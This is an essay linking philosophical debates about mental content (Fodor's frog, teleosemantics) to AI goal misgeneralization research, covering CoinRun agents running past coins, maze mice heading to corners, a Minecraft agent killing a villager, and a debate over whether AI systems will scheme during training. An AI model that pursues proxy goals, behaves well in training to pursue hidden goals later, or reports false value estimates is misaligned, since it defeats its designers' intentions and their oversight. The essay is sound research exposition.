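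Long disagreement is weak evidence on its own, because people also argue for decades about questions that have answers. Withrington would add that the way biologists describe animals when explaining their behavior provides a neutral test. Bergman accepts that scientists usually attribute one definite content, and that he has to explain why. In the 2024 paper he borrows an idea from the philosopher Frances Egan, who treats such attributions as tools that researchers choose to suit their purposes. A researcher will say "insect" when explaining how frogs survive and "speck" when explaining how their eyes work. Egan thinks the attributions do not describe an underlying reality, whereas Bergman thinks each describes only part of it.

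Bergman's argument is more persuasive when we look at what Neander and Millikan agree on. Both accept that the detector responds to small dark moving things, and that snapping at them helped because they were food. Each of these facts gives rise to a norm for the signal. The two disagree only over which norm to call "the content", and Bergman proposes calling them all contents, since this leaves out none of the facts.

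Bergman distinguishes this from the philosopher Donald Davidson's view that several interpretations of a speaker can describe the same state of mind equally well, much as a temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Either number is complete by itself, whereas Bergman holds that a description of the frog's signal leaves something out if it mentions only one of the signal's contents.

### Two tests

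A theory of content can rule out some answers and still give absurd ones. Bergman's example is the crude theory that a thought is about whatever helped cause it. On this theory, his thought that his mother is tall is about both her height of 180 cm and his being at his parents' house for Christmas, because both helped cause it. The theory does rule out the first moon landing, which did not help cause the thought, but its answer is still absurd. Bergman proposes two tests that any theory of content should pass, whether it gives one answer or several.

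Contents pass the test of theoretical adequacy if they can do the work we want from them. Bergman lists three jobs: content should set a standard that a representation can fail to meet, make sense of the behaviour the representation produces, and be something the representation is a sign of. On his view, each content sets its own standard, and together they form a "mosaic". For example, a frog that snaps at a speck of dirt is right in one respect and wrong in another.

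One objection is that truth is all or nothing. Bergman replies that being correct need not be the same as being true for a representation. Only propositions are true or false, and one signal may be linked to several of them. He admits that he must then explain how we can call a sentence true if sentences can also be linked to several propositions.

For the other two jobs, he suggests giving each content a score, based on Martínez's analysis. In the earlier example of a hundred signals, "small dark moving thing" would score higher as what the signal indicates, and "food" would score higher as an explanation of the snap. Someone who knows both scores knows more about the frog than someone who knows only one. This works because the contents are compatible, whereas a signal that meant both "insect" and "no insect" could not do either job.

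A theory is extensionally adequate if it fits the contents that people attribute before they have a theory. A theorist who gives one answer for the frog must explain why so many careful observers give another, while Bergman can say that each has noticed a different part of the truth. His difficulty is that basic teleosemantics also allows the signal to be about the image on the retina, since every ancestral catch depended on one, and almost nobody gives that answer. Bergman leaves open whether to accept this content or move to a stricter theory that excludes it. If he chooses a stricter theory, he still has to solve the distality problem that Neander and Schulte took on, even though he accepts several answers.

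### Why beliefs may be definite

If human beliefs were like the frog's signal, there might be no fact about whether you believe that there is a fly in the kitchen or that there is a small dark moving thing in the kitchen. Most philosophers would reject any theory with that result. Bergman argues that basic teleosemantics avoids this result, because beliefs take part in inference and the frog's signal hardly does.

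You might come to believe that there is a fly in the kitchen because you see it, hear it buzz or hear someone complain about it. No single kind of stimulus produces the belief, so it has no low content. Dretske's point about animals that keep learning new signs also counts against the belief being about a list of stimuli.

Bergman adapts this to an imaginary frog that can learn. It swallows a few pellets, finds them unpleasant and stops responding to dark specks that follow the pop of a BB gun. If its signal meant "small dark moving thing", the frog would now be missing things that are there, so learning would have made it worse at representing its surroundings. It seems better to say that the signal was about flies or food all along and that the frog has become better at recognising them. Schulte suggested to Bergman that learning might instead change the signal's content from one list of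 triggers to another, and Bergman accepts that his argument does not rule this out.

He then considers what beliefs do. The frog's signal leads to a snap, so its content may have to include everything the snap needs to succeed, even that the fly is not poisonous. The belief that there is a fly in the kitchen might lead you to close a window, cover the butter or fetch a newspaper, depending on what else you believe and want. These actions need different conditions to succeed, but all depend on there being a fly in the kitchen, so that is what the belief is about. Papineau argued in 1998 that a belief's content is the condition that ensures the satisfaction of whatever desires the belief works with. Bergman thinks "ensures" is too strong, since a true belief can still lead to failure.

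Bergman acknowledges that the argument is incomplete. In the 2024 paper he discusses a problem from Martínez about beliefs that no one could act on, such as the belief that there was food in the Pinatubo volcano during its 1993 eruption. Different rules for interpreting beliefs could give the same answer in every case where a belief ever helped anyone but different answers in this one. A frog that sees a speck moving too fast to catch raises the same problem. Bergman expects teleosemantics to solve it but does not yet offer a solution.

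### Two contents for the toad

Collier denies that the toad's signal is indeterminate. Collier defends a theory on which a state represents C if it has the function of varying along with C, meaning that selection favoured the state because C is more likely when the state occurs. Neander sets a stronger condition, that C must cause the state. For example, a storm is more likely when a barometer's needle falls, but the storm does not make the needle fall, since a drop in air pressure causes both.

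The toad's T5.2 cells fire at small, elongated things that move lengthwise. Being prey does not make the cells fire, but prey is more likely to be present when they do, and selection favoured toads partly for that reason. On Collier's theory, the firing therefore represents both the wormlike shape and prey.

Each content is the answer to a different kind of question. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a visual system: the problem it solves, the steps it takes to solve it, and the physical parts that carry out those steps. Collier uses the wormlike shape to explain the steps, from the retina to the T5.2 cells, and prey to explain what problem the steps solve and why the toad snaps.

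Collier argues that the toad's cells have two functions, catching prey and detecting it by shape, so their firing does not have the single content "wormlike or prey". In Collier's example, all the prey in an imaginary pond is brown, and a rival kind of toad has cells that detect brown things. Both kinds catch the same prey, so neither has an advantage there, and which kind spreads depends on which detector takes fewer resources to grow and run. Detecting prey by shape therefore contributed to the toad's success separately from catching prey.

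Rowlands avoided conflict between the contents by assigning one to the mechanism and the other to the whole animal. Collier thinks one state can have both, and compares such a state to the word "some". "Some of the guests came" means that at least one came, and usually also conveys that not all did. The comparison is loose, because a speaker can withdraw the second part by adding "in fact, all of them did", whereas a toad cannot withdraw either content.

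A harder objection concerns human colour vision, which may have evolved to help our ancestors find ripe fruit. Collier's theory might then appear to imply that seeing red is seeing ripe fruit, which seems wrong. Collier points out that the T5.2 cells connect directly to the part of the brain that controls movement and serve only to catch prey. Human cells that detect red, by contrast, supply information for many purposes. This fits Bergman's point that a belief with many uses does not take its content from any one of them. An old function can also lapse. Feathers, for instance, first spread because they kept animals warm, but later persisted because they made flight possible.

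Bergman and Collier would say nearly the same thing about a toad that snaps at cardboard, that it is right about the shape and wrong about the prey. They disagree about what counts as a content. Bergman counts any condition that past success depended on, provided it varies from one signal to the next. Collier also requires a content to explain something that scientists need to explain, and partly for that reason excludes the light that travels from the worm to the eye. Artiga objected to Goode and Griffiths that content should not depend on researchers' interests. The same objection applies to Collier's requirement, at least until someone can define the excluded conditions without mentioning those interests. Collier hopes this is possible but does not do it.

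### Fodor's argument in reverse

Fodor argued that natural selection could not settle what a frog snaps at, and concluded that there was something wrong with Darwin's theory. Rosenberg accepts the first part and draws the opposite conclusion: natural selection built minds, so minds do not have precise contents. He compares Fodor to Einstein, who objected in 1935 that quantum mechanics implied "spooky action at a distance". Physicists later found that the effect was real. Rosenberg's argument runs as follows:

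1. Physics allows only one process to produce things that seem to have purposes, which is blind variation followed by filtering by the environment.
2. Beliefs and desires have functions, so this process must have shaped them, and only a form of teleosemantics can explain their content without presupposing minds.
3. Teleosemantics cannot choose between "fly", "fly or pellet" and endless other descriptions.
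4. So brain states have no single precise content.

He applies the conclusion to people as well as frogs: "Thought really is much less determinate than language lets on." He thinks language is also less determinate than it seems.

The third step draws support from his view that the environment selects against traits, by removing those that do badly enough, but never selects for them. All other traits survive, including useless ones. A useless gene can lie beside a useful one on the same chromosome and spread with it, and selection cannot separate them until the chromosome happens to break between them.

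But selection against a trait still depends on causes, as Rosenberg's own example shows. Heme, the molecule in blood that carries oxygen, also reflects red light. Selection would act against heme that bound oxygen badly, but not against heme that bound oxygen just as well without reflecting red light. This is Sober's test in negative form. Applied to the frog, it gives no reason to include pellets in the content, because a frog that ignored flies would starve, whereas a frog that ignored pellets would be no worse off. Being food passes the test, and so does being small, dark and moving. Rosenberg's premises therefore support a short list like Bergman's rather than an endless one.

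The second step can also be disputed, because some philosophers base content on information alone. Rosenberg replies that in some fifty years nobody, including Fodor, has made a theory of content work without presupposing minds. That is a fair description of the field, but failure so far does not show that only one approach is possible.

In this paper, Rosenberg denies only that thoughts have precise contents. Denying that they are about anything would threaten his own argument, because his claims would then be about nothing too. Without precise contents, his claims can still conflict with Fodor's.

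### Goals as patterns of behaviour

Belrose and Pope wrote their essay against the worry that AI systems will scheme, that is, behave well in training so that they can pursue hidden goals later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had described an argument that, roughly, training will probably produce a schemer because many possible goals would lead a system to scheme and few would lead it to behave well for the intended reasons. Belrose and Pope reply that the same kind of counting would prove that neural networks only memorise their training examples, since far more functions fit those examples and fail on new ones than fit both. In practice, networks usually do well on new examples. Belrose later explained that their discussion of goals was an extra argument for readers who still thought that counting goals could work.

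That extra argument is against what they call goal realism, the view that a system has an underlying goal that explains its behaviour. On one version, the goal sits in a kind of slot, and someone could replace it without changing the rest of the system. They prefer goal reductionism, the view that a system learns many habits that different circumstances trigger, and that "goal" is a word people use for the overall pattern.

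They use Fodor's frog as a warning. On their reading, Fodor attacked Darwin because he assumed that a frog has a precise inner goal which selection would have to get exactly right. They think people who worry about AI make the same assumption about training. They agree with Rosenberg that the physical world has no room for goals with precise contents. Evolution and training only need to produce systems that behave the right way in all the situations they are likely to encounter. Such systems would be aimed at the right things "in every sense that matters in practice".

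Belrose and Pope add that even an explicit objective inside a system may not describe what the system pursues. They imagine a hospital planner in which one program proposes plans for an operation, a second estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice suit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If the first program proposed an enormous number of plans, they think the chosen plan would exploit quirks in the second program, for instance by having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. They do not expect a clever strategy for preventing lawsuits. This supports their claim that the label "minimise lawsuits" is a poor guide to what the system will do. But in this example the hospital also stops treating patients, and it does so because the planner considers more plans. Good behaviour with a hundred plans would not have shown what the planner would do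 with a billion.

One commenter on the essay pointed out that reductionists could reduce goals to mechanisms inside the system instead of to behaviour. Belrose and Pope had partly anticipated this in a footnote. They argue that an agent's goal cannot change unless its behaviour would change in some possible situation, and that a change of goal without any such effect would have no practical consequences. Since possible situations include unlikely ones, two agents could have different goals on their view even if they behaved identically in every situation they were likely to encounter.

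Another reader gave the example of a chess program that you have never seen promote a pawn to a knight, a legal move that is only rarely the best one. Its past habits give you no reason to expect the move, but if you assume it is trying to win, you would expect the move in positions where a knight wins. The same reader compared goals to nuclear explosions, which are real even though no exact number of splitting atoms separates an explosion from something less. The reader's point was that a goal can have no exact boundary and still let you predict what a system will do in situations it has never encountered.

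A critic also objected that evolution has not made us behave as it "should" in the modern world, where fertility had fallen to 0.78 children per woman in South Korea and about 1 in China. The reply was that the modern world is not a relevant situation for evolution. The critic answered that "relevant" situations are not the same as those a creature is "likely to encounter", since people did encounter the modern world. The critic is right. If "likely" means likely by the standards of the training, good behaviour in likely situations does not show how the system will behave in new ones. If it includes whatever the system will actually meet, training on past cases alone does not guarantee good behaviour.

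The chess commenter also discussed the frog, imagining an AI system that is just as unsettled about whether it wants flies or black dots, but powerful enough to build a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that collects a star's energy. The system could use that energy to make enormous numbers of flies that are also black dots. People would have good reason to object, whichever of the two it "really" wanted. An indeterminate goal does not make a system hesitant or harmless. This seems the most important reply to the essay's use of Fodor, because the worry about capable systems never depended on their goals being exact.

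### When the difference matters

If every small dark moving thing in a pond is a fly, a frog eats the same things whether it wants flies or black dots. The two possible goals have different consequences only when some black dots aren't flies, and Bergman, Rosenberg, and Belrose and Pope can all agree on this. That doesn't mean we can ignore the difference until someone drops dark pellets into the pond.

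Frogs don't change their pond, but a more capable system can change its surroundings. Suppose the imaginary AI system finds that dots of black paint are easier to make than flies. It then has to choose which to make, although nobody has altered its environment. How often the candidate goals lead to different actions therefore depends partly on what the system can do.

The difference also depends on what people want. If they want neither flies nor dots in such numbers, they gain little by finding out which the system prefers. In CoinRun, the designers intended only one of the two candidate goals, so they have good reason to find out which one the agent pursues.

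The rarity of such cases doesn't help much unless the failures also do little harm. Suppose a system handles a million cases, and in ten of them the candidates lead to different actions and the system does the wrong thing. It behaves as intended 99.999 per cent of the time. If each success earns 1 point and each failure loses 1, the total is 999,980. If each failure loses 200,000 points, the total is about minus one million.

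Once we have seen how a system behaves, we still have to decide whether to call its behaviour a mistake. The frog snaps at pellets, and because a frog can hardly learn, "it wants flies and was fooled" and "it wants black dots" may predict the same behaviour. Bergman's imaginary frog can learn, and it stops snapping at pellets once it knows that the pop signals one. If it wanted black dots, knowing that the next one was a pellet would give it no reason to stop. So for an animal or a machine that can learn, the two descriptions predict different behaviour after the first few pellets.

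## What trained agents did when the coin was moved

Researchers tested the coin agents after training had ended, so unlike Bergman's imaginary frog, the agents could not learn from missing the coin. To find out what such an agent pursues, researchers put it in a distinguishing level, where the coin is not at the right-hand end, and watch where it goes.

### Running past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) ran the first tests of this kind in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable spot. The agents still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

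The designers rewarded agents for collecting the coin, which was the intended goal. Reaching the end was a proxy goal, one that earned the same reward in training. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when an agent stays capable in new conditions but pursues something other than the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues separately counted cases where the agent died or got stuck, which are failures of capability.

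An agent that runs to the right often touches the coin by accident, so it can score fairly well on these levels. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. A policy that ignores the screen and cycles between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right got the coin in 55.50 per cent. They thought the 3.63-point difference plausibly came from the trained agent's skill at avoiding lava and monsters. In one of their examples, the trained agent repeatedly jumps against the right-hand wall while the coin lies in plain view behind the agent.

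A fairer comparison keeps the agent the same and hides the coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) did this in *Goal Misgeneralization* using agents trained with a different algorithm, averaging over ten training runs. The agents scored nearly the same whether or not the coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison and found a slightly larger effect, since their agents missed the visible coin less often than a policy that treats it as invisible would. So seeing the coin had little effect on these agents, though perhaps some.

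Either goal earned the same reward, so the agents must have learned to go right partly because of inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to settle on one rule among several that fit its training equally well. Langosco and colleagues expect this bias to favour proxies that use simpler features or give more frequent signs of progress. An agent can move further right at almost every step but can touch the coin only once.

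A forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, suggests why simplicity might matter. If "go to the end" takes fewer weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to specify than "pick up the coin and go to the end", more weights are left free to take any value. More of the possible networks would then have the simpler goal, and training would be more likely to arrive at one of them. The post reports no experiments, and a commenter suggested that the order in which an agent learns things may matter more.

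### A wall the agent could walk through

In training, the coin always lay beside a tall wall, so the agent might have learned to go to the wall rather than to the right. To distinguish these two goals, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it and kept going every time. An agent that sought the wall should have stopped there or come back, so the result favours "move right".

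Adding a passable wall does not settle whether the agent learned to "always travel to the right" or to "go to the end of the level", because it changes neither where the agent starts nor where the level ends. According to the forum post, the two goals would lead to different behaviour if the agent did not start at the left edge, or if the level ended somewhere other than the right.

The same experiment showed a mismatch between two parts of the agent. Langosco's agents learned by an actor-critic method, in which a network has two outputs. The actor is the policy, which chooses the moves, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. Training makes a move more likely if it led to more reward than the critic had estimated. After training, only the actor affects what the agent does.

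Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They also mapped which parts of the image most influenced the estimate, and the end wall had at least as much influence as the coin. In a typical level with a passable wall, the estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the actor kept moving past that point.

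The actor and critic shared the same visual processing and learned from the same levels, yet they followed different proxies. Langosco and colleagues attribute this to different inductive biases, which probably come from the two outputs' different tasks. The critic has to estimate how far away the reward is, because each step of delay multiplies its value by 0.999. A reward of 10 is worth about 9.9 from ten steps away and about 8.2 from 200. The wall is a good landmark for estimating that distance. The actor only has to choose the next move, and moving right was nearly always a good choice. No agent got past the wall in training, so there was no training data from the area where the two proxies conflict.

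The critic's estimate of future reward is also the closest thing this agent has to a report. A high estimate at an end wall with no coin is false, because no reward is coming.

### A corner, a yellow line and a set of keys

Langosco and colleagues also tested agents on other pairs of features. In their first maze game, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese, which in training was always in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) reports the same result for an agent trained on the ordinary reward. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) found that their maze network tended to head for the top right corner even in mazes with no explicit goal.

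The second maze is closer to the frog's case, because one object had both features. In training, the mouse got its reward for reaching a randomly placed yellow diagonal line. At test, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red line, so the mouse could match the colour or the shape but not both. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, excluding those in which the only route to the gem ran through the red line.

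Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that it is not quite right to say the agent had learned to seek yellow things. They first noticed that shrinking the game's picture to the size the agent receives made the line invisible about half the time, and the gem only about a fifth of the time. So they built a simpler maze with clearer objects, which also cut the training time from 40 hours to 40 minutes and let them train over 1,000 agents.

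They trained 100 of these agents to reach a yellow line, varying only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the levels it trains on. Most agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as before. Given a yellow gem and a green line, many chose the line and others chose the gem.

The agents behave this way because they receive a picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red and green together, so an agent can find a yellow line using the red grid alone or the green grid alone. In the green grid, a green line looks the same as the yellow line from training, a red line is missing, and the yellow gem shows up clearly. An agent that relies on that grid will therefore seem to prefer shape in one test and colour in the other. Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked this by giving agents a choice between a green line and a red line. The results predicted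 fairly well which agents would prefer the yellow gem to the red line, accounting for 56 per cent of the variation.

Some agents did not fit the pattern. One preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so shape may also have affected its choices. Of 512 agents trained on a white line, only one was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. These agents trained with the same reward on the same kind of levels, and most were about equally good at the task. The task and the reward therefore did not fully determine what the agents would go for when the features were separated, and chance played a part.

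A much larger agent made a mistake more like the frog's. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied VPT, an agent with 250 million weights that learned Minecraft from videos of people playing and then from reward. VPT usually begins by chopping down a tree. They put a villager in brown clothes under some leaves and fenced him in with invisible blocks so that he couldn't run away when the agent hit him. In roughly 30 per cent of episodes, the agent punched the villager to death. They compare the agent to male Australian jewel beetles, which mistake brown beer bottles for females.

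The villager looked like a trunk but provided no wood, much as a pellet looks like a fly but provides no food. Yet the agent did not treat the villager exactly like a real tree. In front of a real tree, it often gives attacking a probability above 99.99 per cent. In a preliminary trial, Jucys and colleagues let it attack only when this probability was at least 99 per cent. It left the villager alone, but later got stuck because it could no longer dig through grass. They caution that they studied a single trained network, and that a run with a different seed might behave differently.

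In the last of Langosco's games, the agent needs keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. The proxy, collecting keys, is therefore a means to the intended goal. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. At test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to reach the icons in the corner of the screen that show the keys it is carrying.

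This case is less clear than the others because "collect keys" never fully described what earned the reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) notes that a proxy goal is hard to define for this game and instead uses the average number of keys the agent is carrying. Its distinguishing levels have at most three chests within reach, so an agent carrying more than three keys probably overvalues collecting them.

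### Agents and devices

Calling any of this behaviour "pursuing a goal" needs some justification, since a broken agent also fails to get the coin. Langosco and colleagues adapted a test that the computer scientist Laurent Orseau and others proposed in 2018. It compares two explanations of the path an agent took. The first treats the agent as trying to reach some goal, and the second treats it as a device that follows a fixed rule from what it observes to what it does. Each explanation covers many possibilities, so the test averages over them:

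p_agent(path) = sum over goals R of P(path | R) × prior(R)

p_device(path) = sum over rules d of P(path | d) × prior(d)

The prior is how likely each goal or rule is before anyone sees the path. By their definition, a policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward at test time and its paths are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. The same calculation shows which goals best fit the path.

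The experiment used a 20 by 20 grid. The possible goals were the squares an agent could reach, all equally likely beforehand. The devices chose a move according to whether the square ahead was empty, a wall, the start or the goal. Both explanations allowed for some random moves. The scores below are minus the logarithm of each probability, so a lower score means a better explanation.

| Path | Agent score | Device score | Probability that it is an agent |
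|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal, which is where it was in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The second row is goal misgeneralization and the third is a failure of capability. The wandering path lasted up to 50 steps, with four possible moves at each. Guessing all 50 moves at random gives a score of 50 × ln 4, or 69.3, so neither the device explanation nor the agent explanation did noticeably better than guessing. The device explanation came out about 14 times as probable.

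Langosco and colleagues generated these paths with simple rules designed to imitate each kind of behaviour, not with trained networks. The table therefore shows that the test sorts clear cases correctly, but it does not measure how goal-directed the coin agent is. The researchers say that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments and that it is hard to choose a sensible prior over goals. CoinRun would be an awkward case anyway, because Armstrong's blind policy is a device and got the coin almost as often as the trained agent. Only the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards would favour the agent explanation, and that skill would serve any goal further along the level.

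Shah and colleagues use a looser definition, under which an agent's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the agent does well at that goal without further training, whether or not it represents the goal internally. Several goals can be consistent with the same behaviour. The definition also requires that the agent be able to do what the designers intended, which excludes cases where the agent misses the coin only because it can't get there. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for cases where two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but not outside it.

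On either definition, the coin tests show that the agent is disposed to go right in a wide range of levels, whether or not there is a coin to the right. They do not show that anything in the network represents the right-hand end of the level, or that the agent would take an unusual route to get there.

### Inside the maze network

Researchers can study what a network represents by looking at its activations, the numbers it computes between receiving the picture and choosing a move. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) did this with one of the maze networks trained by Langosco's group. The group had trained 15, each with the cheese placed in a top-right region of a different size, from one square across to 15. Mini and colleagues mostly studied the network trained with a region five squares across, so the cheese was not always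 in the exact corner during training, but it was never far from it.

Mini and colleagues tested this network on about 5,000 mazes with the cheese outside the training region, choosing mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverge. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. The networks trained with the cheese in a region only one or two squares across did not pursue it outside the top right five-by-five area.

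Always guessing "cheese" would therefore be right 71.4 per cent of the time. Mini and colleagues predicted the mouse's choice correctly 82.4 per cent of the time with a statistical model that used three distances: from the cheese to the corner, and from the point where the routes split to the cheese, both in steps and in a straight line. The further away the cheese was, the less likely the mouse was to go for it. The straight-line distance mattered even after they allowed for the number of steps. It shouldn't matter to a mouse that was only trying to reach the cheese quickly, since walls can make the route to a nearby cheese long. They conclude that the network has more than one goal and that its surroundings determine which one it pursues.

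They then found part of the mechanism. About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called channels. They picked out by eye 11 channels with high values at the position of the cheese. To test whether the network uses these channels, they replaced the values with those from another maze and checked whether the network's preferred move changed at the point where the routes split. Over 200 mazes, the move changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

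They could also steer the mouse by setting one number out of 32,768 to a high value, which often sent the mouse past the real cheese to the matching part of the maze. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

One check gave a weaker result. Mini and colleagues measured the average change in the probabilities of all moves when they replaced the values in the 11 channels. The change was 1.26 per cent with the cheese somewhere else and 0.88 per cent with it in the same place. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54 and 0.60 per cent. The original 11 channels therefore affect behaviour in some way other than through the cheese's position. Mini and colleagues suggest that they may have picked channels with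 a large influence in general.

The experiments show that a network can detect something without pursuing it. In the mazes where the mouse ran to the corner, the network could still have detected where the cheese was. Mini and colleagues recorded how the activations changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting this difference made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, often as if they had hidden it, but adding the difference did not make the mouse more likely to do so. Adding a similar difference for the corner drew the mouse to the corner, while subtracting it had no effect.

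A later post, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, traced the same network's choice to its last convolutional layer, where many channels correspond to a direction such as "up" or "left". When the cheese is in the region where it appeared during training, these channels favor directions that lead to it. When the cheese is elsewhere, they often favor directions that lead to the corner. The mouse moves in the direction with the strongest combined support from the channels, so nothing in this layer has to represent "the goal" as a whole.

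Mini and colleagues found a pattern that goes along with the cheese, and when they changed it, the mouse changed course. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a study of a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, objects that work of this kind finds what networks represent without explaining the procedure they have learned. That explanation is missing, but changing the pattern still gives stronger evidence than a probe, a small program that researchers train to read information out of a network's activations. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), probes on a language model that moves around a grid placed the goal less than two squares from its true position on average, even on a 15 by 15 grid. This shows only that the information is in the network.

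Another approach is to train a policy that people can read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes one in the form of a decision tree, a series of simple questions that lead to a move. In every training level, the goal was in the top right corner and the lava was in the same place. A reader can see from the tree, without testing it with the goal moved, that it solves only that layout and has not learned to go to the goal in general.

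### Predicting the preference from the training

If inductive bias decides between goals that fit the training equally well, a good account of that bias should predict which goal an agent learns. Brown and Young (2026) tried to provide such an account in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 298 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. Some agents trained on one target object, and others on one and then a second. They then had each agent choose between two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including some with shapes that no agent had seen before.

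Brown and Young first tested whether the agents' choices were consistent. Training had not required consistency in choices the agents had never faced. If each object has a score, the chance that the agent picks A over B should depend only on the difference between their scores, through the formula 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B)). An agent that picks A over B 73 per cent of the time, and B over C 73 per cent of the time, should then pick A over C 88 per cent of the time. Brown and Young worked out the scores from some of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in the others. The predictions were correct in 89.73 per cent of cases.

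Their account of the bias gives each feature a value and assumes that training raises the values of the target's features until their sum is high enough, with some features gaining value faster than others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that shape gains value four times as fast as colour and that training stops when the sum reaches 1. After training on a red cross, "cross" has a value of 0.8 and "red" has a value of 0.2. The agent would then prefer a blue cross to a red ring, although its training rewards did not favour shape over colour.

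If the agent next trains on a black cross, which already has a value of 0.8, it can gain only 0.2 more, with 0.16 going to "cross" and 0.04 to "black". Had it trained only on the black cross, "black" would have a value of 0.2. The earlier training on the red cross has kept "black" from gaining much value, while "red" still has a value of 0.2. The agent would therefore prefer a red ring to a black ring, although its most recent rewards came from a black object. Brown and Young found both effects in their agents, which kept values from the first stage and gave less value to a new feature when the two targets shared another feature. This gives some support to the commenter who thought the order of learning would matter, though a version of the model that ignored the order did almost as well.

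Brown and Young's model uses 57 parameters to cover all 298 agents. When they fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it also predicted the choices of agents trained in two. They tested only one kind of network and one training algorithm, and trained each agent from only one random seed. Their agents relied more on shape than on colour, whereas Langosco's went for the yellow gem. This difference is hard to explain. Brown and Young's agents saw larger pictures, which may have made shapes easier to recognise, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents mostly relied on a colour grid even when the shapes were easy to see.

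## What changes when training sometimes separates the features

The agents that chose between a yellow gem and a red line had never faced that choice in training, so only inductive bias and chance could determine what they chose. The frog's pond, however, contained drifting specks, which gave a slight advantage to any detector that ignored them, though perhaps not enough for better eyesight to evolve. Similarly, a few training levels with the coin in an unusual place favour seeking the coin over running to the right, but if such levels are too rare, the advantage may be too small to affect what the agent learns.

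### How rare is too rare

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues analyze this case mathematically. They classify levels by how well an agent that pursued the proxy goal perfectly would do on the intended goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every best way of pursuing the proxy is also a best way of pursuing the intended goal. It is distinguishing if at least one best way of pursuing the proxy falls short on the intended goal by more than some amount, C.

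In a maze where the intended goal is to reach the cheese and the proxy is to reach the corner, a level with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing. So is a level with the cheese in the only corridor that leads to the corner, because the mouse has to pass the cheese. If two equally short routes lead to the corner and only one passes the cheese, the level is distinguishing, but a mouse heading for the corner still gets the full reward if it happens to take the route with the cheese. Training on a distinguishing level can therefore correct the agent, but it may not.

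The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which tries to make an agent's average return as high as possible. The return is the total reward from a level, with later rewards counting for a little less, and the theorem assumes that it always lies between 0 and 1. Real training never quite reaches the best possible average, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues suppose that it may end with any policy within some tolerance of the best. If the share of distinguishing levels in training is no larger than the tolerance, one of those policies pursues the proxy perfectly. The reasoning is short:

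1. Take a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in every level and, where it has a choice, does so in the way that earns least on the intended goal.
2. In non-distinguishing levels it loses nothing.
3. In each distinguishing level it loses at most 1, because returns lie between 0 and 1.
4. Its average loss in training is therefore at most the share of distinguishing levels.
5. If that share is within the tolerance, the policy counts as near-optimal.

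Suppose 2 per cent of training levels are distinguishing and the tolerance is 0.05. The agent later moves to a setting where 90 per cent of levels are distinguishing, and pursuing the proxy can lose more than 0.5 on each of those levels.

| | In training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of distinguishing levels | 2% | 90% |
| Loss in each of them | more than 0.5, at most 1 | more than 0.5, at most 1 |
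| Average loss over all levels | at most 0.02 | more than 0.45 |
| Within the tolerance of 0.05? | yes | no |

If more than 5 per cent of levels were distinguishing, the theorem would no longer apply to this case, but that alone would not make the agent safe. At 6 per cent, a policy that loses about 0.5 in each distinguishing level loses only about 0.03 on average, still within the tolerance. The limit on average loss rules out the proxy only when the share multiplied by the loss exceeds the tolerance, which here requires a share of about 10 per cent.

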